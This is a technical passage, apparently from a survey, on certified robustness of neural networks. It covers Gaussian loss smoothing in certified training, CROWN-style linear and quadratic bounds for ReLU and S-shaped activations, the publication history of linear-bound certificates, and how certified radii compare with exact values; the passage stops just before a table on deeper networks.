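In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) smoothed the loss without changing the bounds. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of the weights, each slightly perturbed by normally distributed noise. Averaging turns a jump in the loss into a steep but continuous slope. They proved that the smoothed loss is differentiable everywhere, provided the original does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local optima less sharp.

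The size of the perturbations matters. On a small convolutional network, perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left an unwanted local minimum in place, while a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed it. At 0.0005, the loss was almost flat, so training would have had little gradient to follow.

Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so Balauca and colleagues tested two approximations. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of weights perturbed in opposite directions and estimates the slope from the differences. It needs no gradients but many evaluations. The second, RGS, averages the gradients at a few perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster.

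RGS has a theoretical weakness because the gradients on either side of a jump contain no information about the jump. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, CROWN's lower bound has gradient 0 just below w = 0 and 1 just above it, so the average gradient is +0.5. But with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smoothed bound falls at a rate of about 3.5 at w = 0. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS has no guarantee for functions with jumps and rely on its performance in practice.

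They trained a three-layer convolutional network with PGPE and with ordinary gradients, using bounds from either interval arithmetic or DeepPoly, a 2019 method that computes the same bounds as CROWN. They then evaluated all the networks with an exact verifier, so the looseness of the training bounds did not affect the evaluation. The table gives the share of test images certified.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Intervals, ordinary | CROWN bounds, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN bounds, PGPE |
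|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, the tighter bounds did better than intervals in all four settings, which supports the explanation that the shape of the loss had been hurting their results. But ordinary interval training still gave the best result for the larger pixel changes, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 smoothing made the network trained with CROWN's bounds slightly worse. The comparison is also not completely even, because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

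Since PGPE needs no gradients, it can also train with alpha-CROWN's optimised slopes. On an even smaller MNIST network, this raised the certified share from 85.0% to 85.2%. The gain is too small to mean much, but alpha-CROWN performed only one optimisation step for each bound.

RGS made it possible to train five-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN bounds with RGS reached 54.9% on the smaller of two such networks, while the best interval-based method, which also trains on attacked images, reached 53.8%. On a wider network, CROWN with RGS reached 59.3% and the interval-based method 56.4%. However, the interval-based method reached 63.2% with a seven-layer network, a size at which CROWN's bounds required too much computation to use throughout training.

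*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) covers how to evaluate certified training based on interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) covers training certified networks with help from teacher networks whose robustness is empirical rather than proved.

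## CROWN for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and with quadratic bounds

CROWN's general theorem covers any activation function that two straight lines can enclose between l and u. Tanh, sigmoid and arctan are curved everywhere, unlike ReLU, so every neuron adds some error, although a narrow interval keeps it small. Zhang and colleagues use the same rules for all three functions because each is S-shaped, which means it always rises, bending upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right.

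### Lines around an S-shaped curve

The choice of lines depends on the signs of l and u. If both are positive, the curve bends downwards over the whole interval, so the chord, the straight line joining the curve's two end points, lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. If both are negative, the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it.

Any tangent at a point between l and u is valid. The usual choice is the tangent at the midpoint, which minimises the area between the line and the curve because a line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint, and a line above the curve must be at least as high as the curve there.

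An interval that contains zero is harder, because the curve bends both ways and the chord may cross it. CROWN draws the upper line from the left end point so that it touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. At that point the slope of the line equals the slope of the curve:

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ'(d)

The lower line passes through the right end point and is tangent to the curve at some d ≤ 0. The tangency equations have no simple solution, so CROWN finds each d by binary search.

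| Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | chord | tangent between l and u |
| u ≤ 0 | tangent between l and u | chord |
| l < 0 < u | through the right end point, touching the curve left of zero | through the left end point, touching the curve right of zero |

If the upper line would touch the curve beyond u, outside the neuron's input range, the chord lies above the curve and CROWN can use it as the upper line instead. The tangent would still be valid, but the chord is lower. Similarly, CROWN can use the chord as the lower line if the tangent would touch the curve to the left of l.

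### Tanh between −1 and 2

For l = −1 and u = 2, the end points of the tanh curve are (−1, −0.762) and (2, 0.964). The upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve near y = 0.46, with a slope of about 0.816. The lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve near y = −0.77, with a slope of about 0.582. This gives

0.582·y − 0.199 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.816·y + 0.055

Both lines are close to the curve at the left end, where the lower one is 0.02 below it. At y = 2 the upper line reaches 1.69, although tanh never exceeds 1.

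For the interval from −1 to 0.3, the upper line would still touch the curve at 0.46, which is outside the interval, because that point depends only on l. The chord has a slope of about 0.810 and is slightly lower than the upper line at the right end, at 0.291 compared with 0.300.

The binary search must stop on the side of the touching point that keeps the bound valid. The exact touching point is about 0.458. If a program rounded this up to 0.46 and used the curve's slope there, the line would dip about 0.002 below the curve and no longer be an upper bound. Rounding down makes the line slightly steeper and keeps it valid.

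Very flat curves cause another numerical problem. CROWN's theorem writes a line as α·(y + β), and β can become huge when the slope α is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues recommend computing α·β directly in that case.

### Replacing the lower line with a parabola

A straight line cannot match a ReLU on both sides of its kink. For l = −2 and u = 2, CROWN's lower line is y, which is 2 below the ReLU at the left end. Fast-Lin's lower line is y/2, which is 1 below it at both ends. The parabola y·(y + 2)/4 is a closer lower bound, since it meets the ReLU at −2, 0 and 2 and is never more than 0.25 below it.

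CROWN-Quad, the quadratic version of CROWN, allows curved bounds by adding a term η·y² to a line. For an unstable ReLU, one valid lower bound is y·(y − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at l, 0 and u.

This parabola improves the results for two margins on which CROWN's linear bounds did poorly. For ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.3 at x0 = 0, CROWN certified a radius of only 0.6, although the margin is never below 0.3. With l = −epsilon and u = epsilon, the parabola is x²/(2·epsilon) + x/2. The linear terms cancel, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.3 for every epsilon. For ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5, the certified l-infinity radius rises from 0.75 to about 2.91.

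On the small two-neuron network, however, the parabola gives a looser lower bound on the margin than CROWN's line. At epsilon = 1, the parabola's bound is 0.5, while CROWN's is 1, the true minimum. A straight line is the special case η = 0, so the best quadratic bound is never looser than the best linear one, but a fixed rule for choosing the parabola can produce a looser bound.

### Keeping the quadratic problem solvable

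To bound a network's output from below, CROWN-Quad must minimise a quadratic function. This is easy only if the function is convex, meaning it never bends downwards in any direction. Otherwise it may have many local minima, and finding the lowest can be very hard.

Zhang and colleagues keep the bound convex by restricting the sign of η. If a neuron's output weight is positive, the bound uses its lower curve, which needs η ≥ 0. If the weight is negative, the bound uses the upper curve, which needs η ≤ 0 because the weight flips it. They set η to zero for the upper curve, making it a straight line. For a ReLU, this doesn't loosen the bound, because an upper curve that bends downwards cannot be lower than the chord.

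Even a convex quadratic usually has no simple formula for its minimum over an l-p ball, because the squared terms mix different inputs. CROWN-Quad therefore uses projected gradient descent. Each step moves against the gradient and, if the new point is outside the ball, replaces it with the nearest point in the ball. Zhang and colleagues report that this usually converges within a few steps.

Unlike the search for CROWN's slopes, this descent is not safe to stop early. The value at an unfinished step lies above the quadratic's true minimum, so it might overstate the certificate. Minimizing the tangent plane at the last point over the ball instead would remove this risk, since a convex function's tangent plane lies below it everywhere and the plane's minimum over the ball has a formula.

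With one hidden layer, the quadratic is a function of the input, which ranges over the ball, but in a deeper network it is a function of the previous hidden layer's outputs. Replacing those outputs with parabolas too would produce fourth-degree terms. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting each output vary independently within its own limits, but this discards the dependencies between neurons, as interval arithmetic does. That is probably why they tested CROWN-Quad only on two-layer networks. On an MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons, CROWN-Quad and CROWN with adaptive slopes gave the largest certified radii of the methods that do not compute r0 exactly.

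### Results on tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with each activation function, tuning the training to reach accuracy similar to the ReLU networks'. On CIFAR-10 the sigmoid networks were much less accurate, so the paper leaves them out. The table gives average certified radii for random target classes, and the average time per image for the l-infinity norm.

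| Network | Measure | ReLU | Tanh | Sigmoid | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 x [1024] | l-1 radius | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.94 | 2.33 |
| | l-2 radius | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.445 | 0.303 |
| | l-infinity radius | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| | Time | 1.37 s | 1.78 s | 1.76 s | 1.77 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 x [2048] | l-1 radius | 0.912 | 0.441 | – | 0.462 |
| | l-2 radius | 0.0525 | 0.0254 | – | 0.0252 |
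| | l-infinity radius | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | – | 0.00055 |
| | Time | 49.3 s | 59.7 s | – | 58.0 s |

These radii can't be used to rank the activation functions, because each column belongs to differently trained networks, and a smaller radius may mean either that a network is less robust or only that CROWN's bounds are looser for it. An exact verifier could distinguish between these two explanations, but the paper reports exact results only for small ReLU networks.

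The paper also gives two different depths for the MNIST networks, although its CIFAR-10 depths are consistent. Its main results list the tanh, sigmoid and arctan values above under 3 x [1024], but its appendix lists the same values under 4 x [1024]. Judging by the running times, the appendix's MNIST depths are probably one too high. Networks that the appendix labels as having three, four and five layers took about 0.3, 1.8 and 4 seconds, while ReLU networks with two, three and four layers took about 0.15, 1.4 and 3.6 seconds.

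Zhang and colleagues say that curved activations add about 20% to the running time. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the increase was between 16% and 25%, depending on the norm and the activation function. On MNIST the increase was between 28% and 40%, if the networks have the same depth.

### What makes a pair of lines the tightest

CROWN's rules produce valid lines but not necessarily the best ones, and several later methods choose the lines differently. VeriNet minimises the area between each line and the curve, while DeepCert sometimes makes the two lines parallel. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2022) compared these two methods and a third on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, usually by a margin of about 1% or less.

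Their two-input example shows that, as with ReLU, the lines with the smallest area do not always give the best bound. Two sigmoid neurons each receive values between −2 and 2, and the network's decision stands if its margin is positive. The smallest-area lines, which CROWN's rule also gives, put the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, so they do not prove the decision safe. Tangents at the end points of the interval are much further from the curve on average, but they put the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which does prove it safe. Lines optimised for the final bound give 0.307 to 5.693.

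Zhang and colleagues therefore define tightness by the bounds on the network's outputs. With one hidden layer, l and u do not depend on the choice of lines, and gradient descent can find the tightest lines. With more layers, each choice also changes l and u for later neurons, and the problem is no longer convex.

Their tool, NeWise, uses a simpler rule for deeper networks. Its upper line must be exact at u and its lower line exact at l, so that neither exaggerates the neuron's output range. Among such lines, it picks those with the smallest area. For tanh between −1 and 2, these are the tangents at the two end points:

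0.420·y − 0.342 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.071·y + 0.823

For tanh on the interval [−1, 2], the tangent lines at the two endpoints enclose an area of 2.97, compared with 1.11 for CROWN's lines. But the tangent lines give the neuron's exact output range, −0.762 to 0.964, while CROWN's lines give a wider range of −0.781 to 1.687.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal when all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input affects every first-layer neuron in the same direction. All neurons then reach their highest values at the same input, where NeWise's upper lines are exact. For the same reason, interval arithmetic also gives the exact range of each class score in such a network, which limits the significance of the result. The restriction also lowers accuracy. The non-negative networks in the experiments classified only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

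On sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, NeWise's average certified radius was up to 96% larger than a competitor's. The improvement of up to 251% reported in the paper's abstract is the increase in the standard deviation of the radii across images, not in their average. Among networks with weights of both signs, NeWise did better than the other methods on all 11 convolutional ones, but on the nine fully connected ones its radii were 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet.

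### Lines that a program can tune

Since no fixed rule is best for every network, later work made the lines adjustable, as alpha-CROWN does for ReLU. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) derives a formula for changing a line's slope while keeping it a valid bound on the sigmoid. The tangents with slope α touch the curve where cosh(y) = 1/(2α) − 1. The positive solution gives an upper line and the negative one a lower line. For α = 0.2, the upper line is 0.2·y + 0.531 and touches the curve at y = 0.96. The method computes the permitted range of slopes for each neuron in advance, then searches within it by gradient ascent.

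*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) treats choosing the bounding lines for sigmoid and tanh as an automated algorithm configuration problem.

Networks use many activation functions with different shapes, so deriving bounds for each one separately becomes laborious. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) sorts common ones into convex and S-shaped. The exponential linear unit, which equals y for positive y and a·(exp(y) − 1) otherwise, is convex for a up to 1 and S-shaped for larger a.

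GELU, an activation function common in language models, multiplies its input y by the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. Its curve bends upwards between −√2 and √2 and downwards on either side. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) works through the possible positions of the interval and chooses chords and tangents for each.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* avoids most of this work. Its method, SLiR, takes a line of any slope m and shifts it up just far enough to lie on or above the curve between l and u. The required shift is the largest value of σ(y) − m·y on that interval. This maximum is at an endpoint or where the curve's slope equals m, so SLiR needs to check only a few points.

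For tanh between −1 and 2 with m = 0.5, the candidates are −1, 2 and ±0.88. The largest value of tanh(y) − 0.5·y is 0.266, at y = 0.88, so the upper line is 0.5·y + 0.266. The smallest is −0.266, at y = −0.88, so the lower line is 0.5·y − 0.266. Any slope gives a valid pair of lines this way, so the program can search for the best slopes.

Where no formula gives these points, SLiR encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments, then shifts lines against those chains. It builds the chains once, before it searches for slopes. For one set of functions, SLiR needs 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in alpha-CROWN. It verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

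### Products, attention and splitting

Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. A line in one variable cannot enclose a product, but a plane can. Suppose x lies between xL and xU, and y between yL and yU. Since (x − xL)·(y − yL) is never negative,

x·y ≥ yL·x + xL·y − xL·yL

The same argument with the upper limits, (xU − x)·(yU − y) ≥ 0, gives another lower plane. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two planes in adjustable proportions. Any mixture is a valid bound, so gradient steps can tune the proportions, as they tune the slope for a ReLU. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also encloses each one-variable function in a transformer between two lines.

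Shi and colleagues combined these bounds with branch and bound in GenBaB. Unlike a ReLU, a curved function does not become straight when split, so each piece still needs linear bounds, but these fit more closely than the bounds on the whole curve. The best place to split is often neither zero nor the interval's midpoint, so GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table.

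The table below gives results for CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 1/255. Each test set contained 100 cases. Shi and colleagues had removed every case that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could break.

| Activation | Proved with adjustable lines | Proved with splitting as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 60 |
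| GELU | 44 | 82 |

Splitting helped most with the sine function, which bends repeatedly and is hard to enclose between two lines over a wide interval.

On a vision transformer with one layer and three attention heads, adjustable bounds alone proved 1 of 67 cases and GenBaB proved 49, but splitting only the transformer's ReLUs proved 47.

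## Were these the first linear-bound certificates?

Fast-Lin and CROWN combine several ideas: enclosing a ReLU between straight lines, computing a certificate without an optimisation solver, choosing the lower line separately for each neuron, and covering activation functions other than ReLU. Some of these ideas had been published before 2018, and several groups were working on the others at the same time.

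### Straight lines around a ReLU

In May 2017, almost a year before Fast-Lin, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed unstable ReLUs between straight lines. If y is the value entering the neuron and h the value leaving it, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l)

The last of these is the upper line that Fast-Lin and CROWN use. Ehlers kept both 0 and y as lower lines, so the three constraints form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Fast-Lin and CROWN each use a single lower line a·y, with a between 0 and 1, that never rises above the triangle's lower boundary. The triangle is therefore at least as tight, but using both lower lines at once requires a linear program.

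Ehlers built these constraints into Planet, an exact verifier. Planet uses a SAT solver, which searches for true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, to set each neuron on or off. Before each decision, a linear program checks whether any input could still satisfy the relaxed constraints. If none can, Planet discards every on/off pattern that contains the decisions made so far. It then looks for a smaller set of those decisions that already conflict, to rule out more patterns at once.

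The triangle requires bounds l and u. Planet gets its first bounds from interval arithmetic, then tightens them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the relaxed network. Tighter bounds give tighter triangles, so Planet can repeat the process. These linear programs also include the property under test. For robustness, this is the condition that the rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class, so the bounds only have to hold for counterexamples.

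On the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the triangle relaxation is enough to prove the ball safe without splitting any neurons. At epsilon = 1, the smallest margin in the relaxed network is 1, so adding the condition g ≤ 0 leaves no solution and the ball is safe. The same argument works for every epsilon below the exact radius of 1.5. On harder networks, Planet may still have to split many neurons.

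### The same bounds from a dual program

Certificates that don't need a solver go back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the norms of the layers. The important date for certificates based on linear relaxation is 2 November 2017, when Wong and Kolter released the first version of *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). They noted that Ehlers had used the same bound for a single ReLU.

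Wong and Kolter start from a linear program that minimises the margin over the relaxed network. This program has a dual, a second linear program in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the first program's minimum, and therefore a valid certificate. The best dual solution gives the tightest bound, but a certificate doesn't require solving either program.

For an unstable neuron that raises the margin, the dual has to combine the constraints h ≥ y and h ≥ 0. Multiplying the first by a and the second by 1 − a, then adding them, gives

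h ≥ a·y

The free dual variable is therefore the slope of the neuron's lower line. If the neuron lowers the margin, the dual uses the upper line instead. Once the slopes are fixed, passing weights backward from the output, one layer at a time, gives the remaining dual variables. This is the same calculation as Fast-Lin's unrolling.

On the small network at epsilon = 1, setting a to u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin's bound of 0.75, and setting a to 1 gives the linear program's minimum of 1.

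The 2017 version already contained the slope u/(u − l) and an algorithm that bounds the hidden neurons layer by layer without a linear-programming solver. That version allowed any lower slope from 0 to 1, so it included Fast-Lin's bounds as a special case.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge in the Fast-Lin paper that, for one choice of Wong and Kolter's dual variables, the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure for computing layer-wise bounds." They add that the derivations are entirely different, and that they chose parallel lines for computational efficiency while Wong and Kolter justified the choice differently. Zhang and colleagues also rate the two methods identically in the CROWN paper's table of earlier methods. They mark both as producing useful bounds, handling several layers and scaling to large networks, but working only for ReLU.

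### What each paper added

Wong and Kolter developed their bounds mainly for certified training, but the bounds can also screen new inputs by flagging any whose epsilon-ball cannot be certified. If an attacker changes an ordinary image's predicted class by moving it at most epsilon, the ball around the altered image contains the original, which the network classifies differently. The altered image therefore cannot be certified and is flagged. The system will also flag some harmless images because they lie close to a decision boundary or the bounds are loose.

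Weng and colleagues focused on measuring the robustness of existing networks. Their derivation needs only the two lines and the signs of the weights, so a reader can check it without knowing duality. They gave one closed formula for all l-p balls and tested it in the l-1, l-2 and l-infinity norms. They also compared the certified radii with exact values of r0 from Reluplex, which showed how much the relaxation underestimated r0 on small networks. The paper's separate contributions were Fast-Lip and a proof that r0 is hard to approximate.

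According to Weng and colleagues, Wong and Kolter also searched for the largest safe epsilon, but they used Newton's method where Fast-Lin uses binary search. Newton's method chooses each new epsilon from the value and slope of the bound at the previous one, while binary search uses only whether each test passed.

Lyu and colleagues write in *Fastened CROWN* that Wong and Kolter reduced verification from a mixed-integer program to a linear program "for the first time", and they call Fast-Lin concurrent work. Luca Daniel co-authored *Fastened CROWN* as well as Fast-Lin and CROWN. Ehlers had relaxed the network to a linear program six months before Wong and Kolter, but used the relaxation within an exact search rather than to replace it.

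The Fast-Lin paper and Wong and Kolter (2018) were concurrent as conference papers, since both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. But Wong and Kolter released their first version almost six months before Weng and colleagues released theirs on 25 April 2018.

### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN's adaptive lower slope has a partial precedent in the same 2017 paper. Wong and Kolter expected the best lower slope to end up at 0 or 1, and noted that the sign of the bound's gradient could be used to choose between them.

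For the margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 0.5, the gradient gives a slope of 0, which is better than CROWN's slope of 1. But the best slope can lie between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.3.

CROWN contributed a rule that needs only a neuron's lower and upper limits, l and u. The rule requires no gradient of the final bound and no repeated passes through the network, so a program can apply it to each neuron as soon as it has computed those limits.

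*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which uses essentially the same rule as CROWN. It also gives the lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area, so the two rules can differ only when u = |l| and the areas are equal. DeepPoly stores two linear constraints and an interval for each neuron, while the CROWN paper writes the same calculation as a product of matrices.

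Singh and colleagues presented DeepPoly at POPL, a programming languages conference, on 16 January 2019, about six weeks after the conference where CROWN appeared. The groups probably arrived at the rule independently. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, credits DeepPoly rather than the earlier CROWN with the state-of-the-art linear approximation of ReLU. DeepPoly also went beyond CROWN's experiments by covering max-pooling, a layer type that outputs the largest of several values, and by proving robustness to image rotations, which do not form an l-p ball.

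### Symbolic intervals and zonotopes

Other groups reached linear bounds through program analysis. Shiqi Wang and colleagues released ReluVal in spring 2018. It extends interval arithmetic by storing each neuron's lower and upper limits as linear expressions in the inputs. These symbolic intervals preserve dependencies between neurons that ordinary intervals discard, but at an unstable neuron ReluVal may have to replace the expressions with constants. On the small network at epsilon = 1, ReluVal would give the first neuron the range 0 to 3 and the margin a lower bound of 0. It tightens its bounds by splitting the input region into smaller pieces, where fewer neurons are unstable.

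*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single ones, to neural networks. AI2 represents these sets as zonotopes, which describe each value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Because the variables are shared, a zonotope can capture dependence between the values of two neurons that depend on the same input.

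After a ReLU, a zonotope needs a new variable to cover the error. The neuron's output becomes a linear expression in y plus or minus a fixed amount, so it lies between two parallel lines. For a slope m between 0 and 1, the upper line must be on or above the ReLU at both l and u, so the vertical distance between the lines is at least the larger of −m·l and (1 − m)·u. The first grows with m and the second shrinks, so the distance is smallest where they are equal, at m = u/(u − l), which gives the same pair of lines as Fast-Lin.

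DeepZ, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses this slope. For the small network at epsilon = 1, let e1 and e2 stand for the two inputs and let e3 be the new variable for the first neuron. The zonotope for the margin is

3.125 − 1.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 + 0.375·e3

Each variable can move the margin up or down by the absolute value of its coefficient. These absolute values add up to 2.375, so the margin lies between 0.75 and 5.5, the same range that Fast-Lin proved. Fast-Lin works backward from the output and DeepZ works forward from the input, but they reach the same bounds for an l-infinity ball when they use the same lines.

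DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding errors. Singh and colleagues report 97% verification accuracy and an average running time of 133 seconds on a network with 88,500 hidden units, for pixel changes of up to 0.1.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

Researchers were verifying networks with curved activation functions before any of these methods existed. Ehlers describes a 2010 method by Pulina and Tacchella that combined a logical solver with approximations, refining them whenever they produced a false counterexample. It handled networks of six nodes. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues used a different solver on networks that controlled an inverted pendulum, and found the problem already challenging at 26 neurons.

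Two faster certificates, Szegedy and colleagues' product of layer norms and Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 method, already covered some curved activation functions. Zhang and colleagues also mention a recent method based on Lagrangian duality, which turns constraints into penalties in the quantity being optimised. They say it can handle general activation functions but trades off the quality of its bounds against scalability.

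DeepZ covers tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU, and appeared at the same conference as CROWN, NeurIPS 2018, so CROWN cannot be called the first scalable method for curved activations. However, CROWN's theorem is not limited to particular activation functions, and it does not require the upper and lower bounding lines to be parallel, as DeepZ's zonotopes do.

### The order of publication

The dates below are those of first release for the first four methods and of the conference for the others.

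| Date | Method | Bound on an unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Planet | one line above and two below, in a linear program |
| 2 November 2017 | Wong and Kolter's dual bounds | one line above, one below with any slope from 0 to 1 |
| 25 April 2018 | Fast-Lin | two parallel lines |
| Spring 2018 | ReluVal | symbolic limits, replaced by constants where necessary |
| May 2018 | AI2 | zonotope |
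| December 2018 | DeepZ | two parallel lines, as part of a zonotope |
| December 2018 | CROWN | one line above, one below with slope 0 or 1 |
| January 2019 | DeepPoly | one line above, one below with slope 0 or 1 |

CROWN arguably published the area-based slope rule first, by a few weeks, and stated the general theorem for backward linear bounds with unequal slopes. Fast-Lin was among the first linear-bound certificates for deep ReLU networks, and the first from this group, but Wong and Kolter had already shown how to compute the same bounds.

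## The certified radii and their distance from the truth

Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a certified radius close to r0 on every network, so how close Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN come on a particular network has to be measured. On the smallest networks in the 2018 papers, Fast-Lin certified between 29% and 46% of r0 for l-infinity changes. On the larger networks r0 is unknown, and attacks targeting a random class succeeded with changes 4 to 21 times the certified radius.

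### How the two papers measured the radii

Weng and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with two to seven layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they tried several learning rates and strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. They took 100 test images, skipping any that the network misclassified, and searched for the certified radius against the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class. For two networks, they also report the radius against all other classes together.

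Weng and colleagues computed upper bounds on r0 using the CW attack for l-2 and l-infinity changes and EAD, an attack that favours changes with a small l-1 norm, for l-1 changes. Zhang and colleagues later tested CROWN on the same networks, images and random targets, so the two papers' figures can be compared directly.

Both papers report only averages, which do not show how many images have a certificate at a given epsilon or whether a few very robust images raise the average. The ratios in this section are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of the per-image ratios.

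### Networks small enough for an exact answer

Reluplex could find r0 within a reasonable time only for the MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The table shows l-infinity radii. LP-Full is a slow baseline that solves a linear program for every neuron, using the same upper line as Fast-Lin and both lower lines.

| Network | Target class | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | LP-Full | Exact r0 | r0 / Fast-Lin |
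|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x [20] | runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0167 | 0.0197 | 0.0415 | 2.2 |
| | random | 0.0309 | 0.0270 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 2.5 |
| | least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0398 | 0.0462 | 0.1171 | 2.6 |
| 3 x [20] | runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0094 | 0.0171 | 0.0423 | 2.7 |
| | random | 0.0229 | 0.0142 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 3.0 |
| | least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0196 | 0.0326 | 0.1045 | 3.4 |

According to the abstract of the Fast-Lin paper, r0 is 2 to 3 times the certified radius. This holds for Fast-Lin in five of the six rows, but the ratio is 3.4 for the least likely class on the three-layer network. For Fast-Lip, it holds only on the two-layer network. On the three-layer network, the ratio is 4.5 to 5.3.

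LP-Full does little better than Fast-Lin here. For the random class on the three-layer network, r0 is 2.8 times LP-Full's radius, compared with 3.0 times Fast-Lin's. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from replacing each ReLU with straight lines at all, and little from Fast-Lin's use of a single lower line with a fixed slope.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* also computed the exact radius r0, using networks that Fast-Lin's developers had shared. It covered l-1 and l-2 changes, which the Reluplex figures do not, as well as l-infinity changes. The gap between r0 and the best certified radius was significant in all three norms and grew with depth. In the l-infinity norm, even the best certified radius was less than half of r0. The certified radii came from the Fast-Lin paper, so this comparison independently checks r0 but not the certificates.

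### Linear programs on wider networks

Reluplex and LP-Full were too slow for networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. A faster baseline, LP, uses Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden neurons and solves a single linear program at the output. It finished on the two- and three-layer MNIST networks. The radii below are for random target classes.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | CROWN | LP |
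|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x [1024] | l-infinity | 0.0308 | 0.0251 | 0.0335 | 0.0339 |
| | l-2 | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.685 | 0.752 |
| | l-1 | 3.88 | 5.10 | 4.18 | 4.47 |
| 3 x [1024] | l-infinity | 0.0222 | 0.0124 | 0.0258 | 0.0243 |
| | l-2 | 0.439 | 0.270 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| | l-1 | 2.60 | 2.26 | 3.00 | 2.92 |

Fast-Lin's radii are 9% to 16% smaller than LP's. On the two-layer network, CROWN's radii fall between the two. On the three-layer network, they are 2% to 6% larger than LP's in every norm. This is possible because LP takes its hidden-layer bounds from Fast-Lin, while CROWN computes its own, tighter ones. CROWN doesn't have this advantage on the two-layer network, where the hidden-layer bounds are exact for every method.

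Fast-Lip gives a larger certified radius than LP for l-1 changes on the two-layer network, 5.10 compared with 4.47. The margin 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x3) from the section on Fast-Lip shows how a bound on the slope can certify a larger radius than a linear program. Every ReLU lowers the margin, so the linear program can use only Fast-Lin's three upper lines and certifies the same radius as Fast-Lin, half of Fast-Lip's.

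Weng and colleagues describe their bounds as within 35% of those from linear programs, and usually within about 10%. The largest gaps are for l-2 changes on the small networks, where the best of their radii was 31% to 34% below LP-Full's. Some of those LP-Full figures are hard to explain. With one hidden layer, Fast-Lin's bounds on the hidden neurons are already exact, so LP and LP-Full should certify the same radius. They do in the l-infinity norm, but for l-2 changes on 2 x [20] with a random target, the paper lists 0.756 for LP and 0.918 for LP-Full. Something other than the hidden-layer bounds must cause this difference, and it may also account for part of the 34% gap.

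### How the gap to attacks grows with depth

The linear programs were also too slow on deeper networks, so attacks provide the only upper bound on r0 there. The next table gives l-infinity averages for random target classes.

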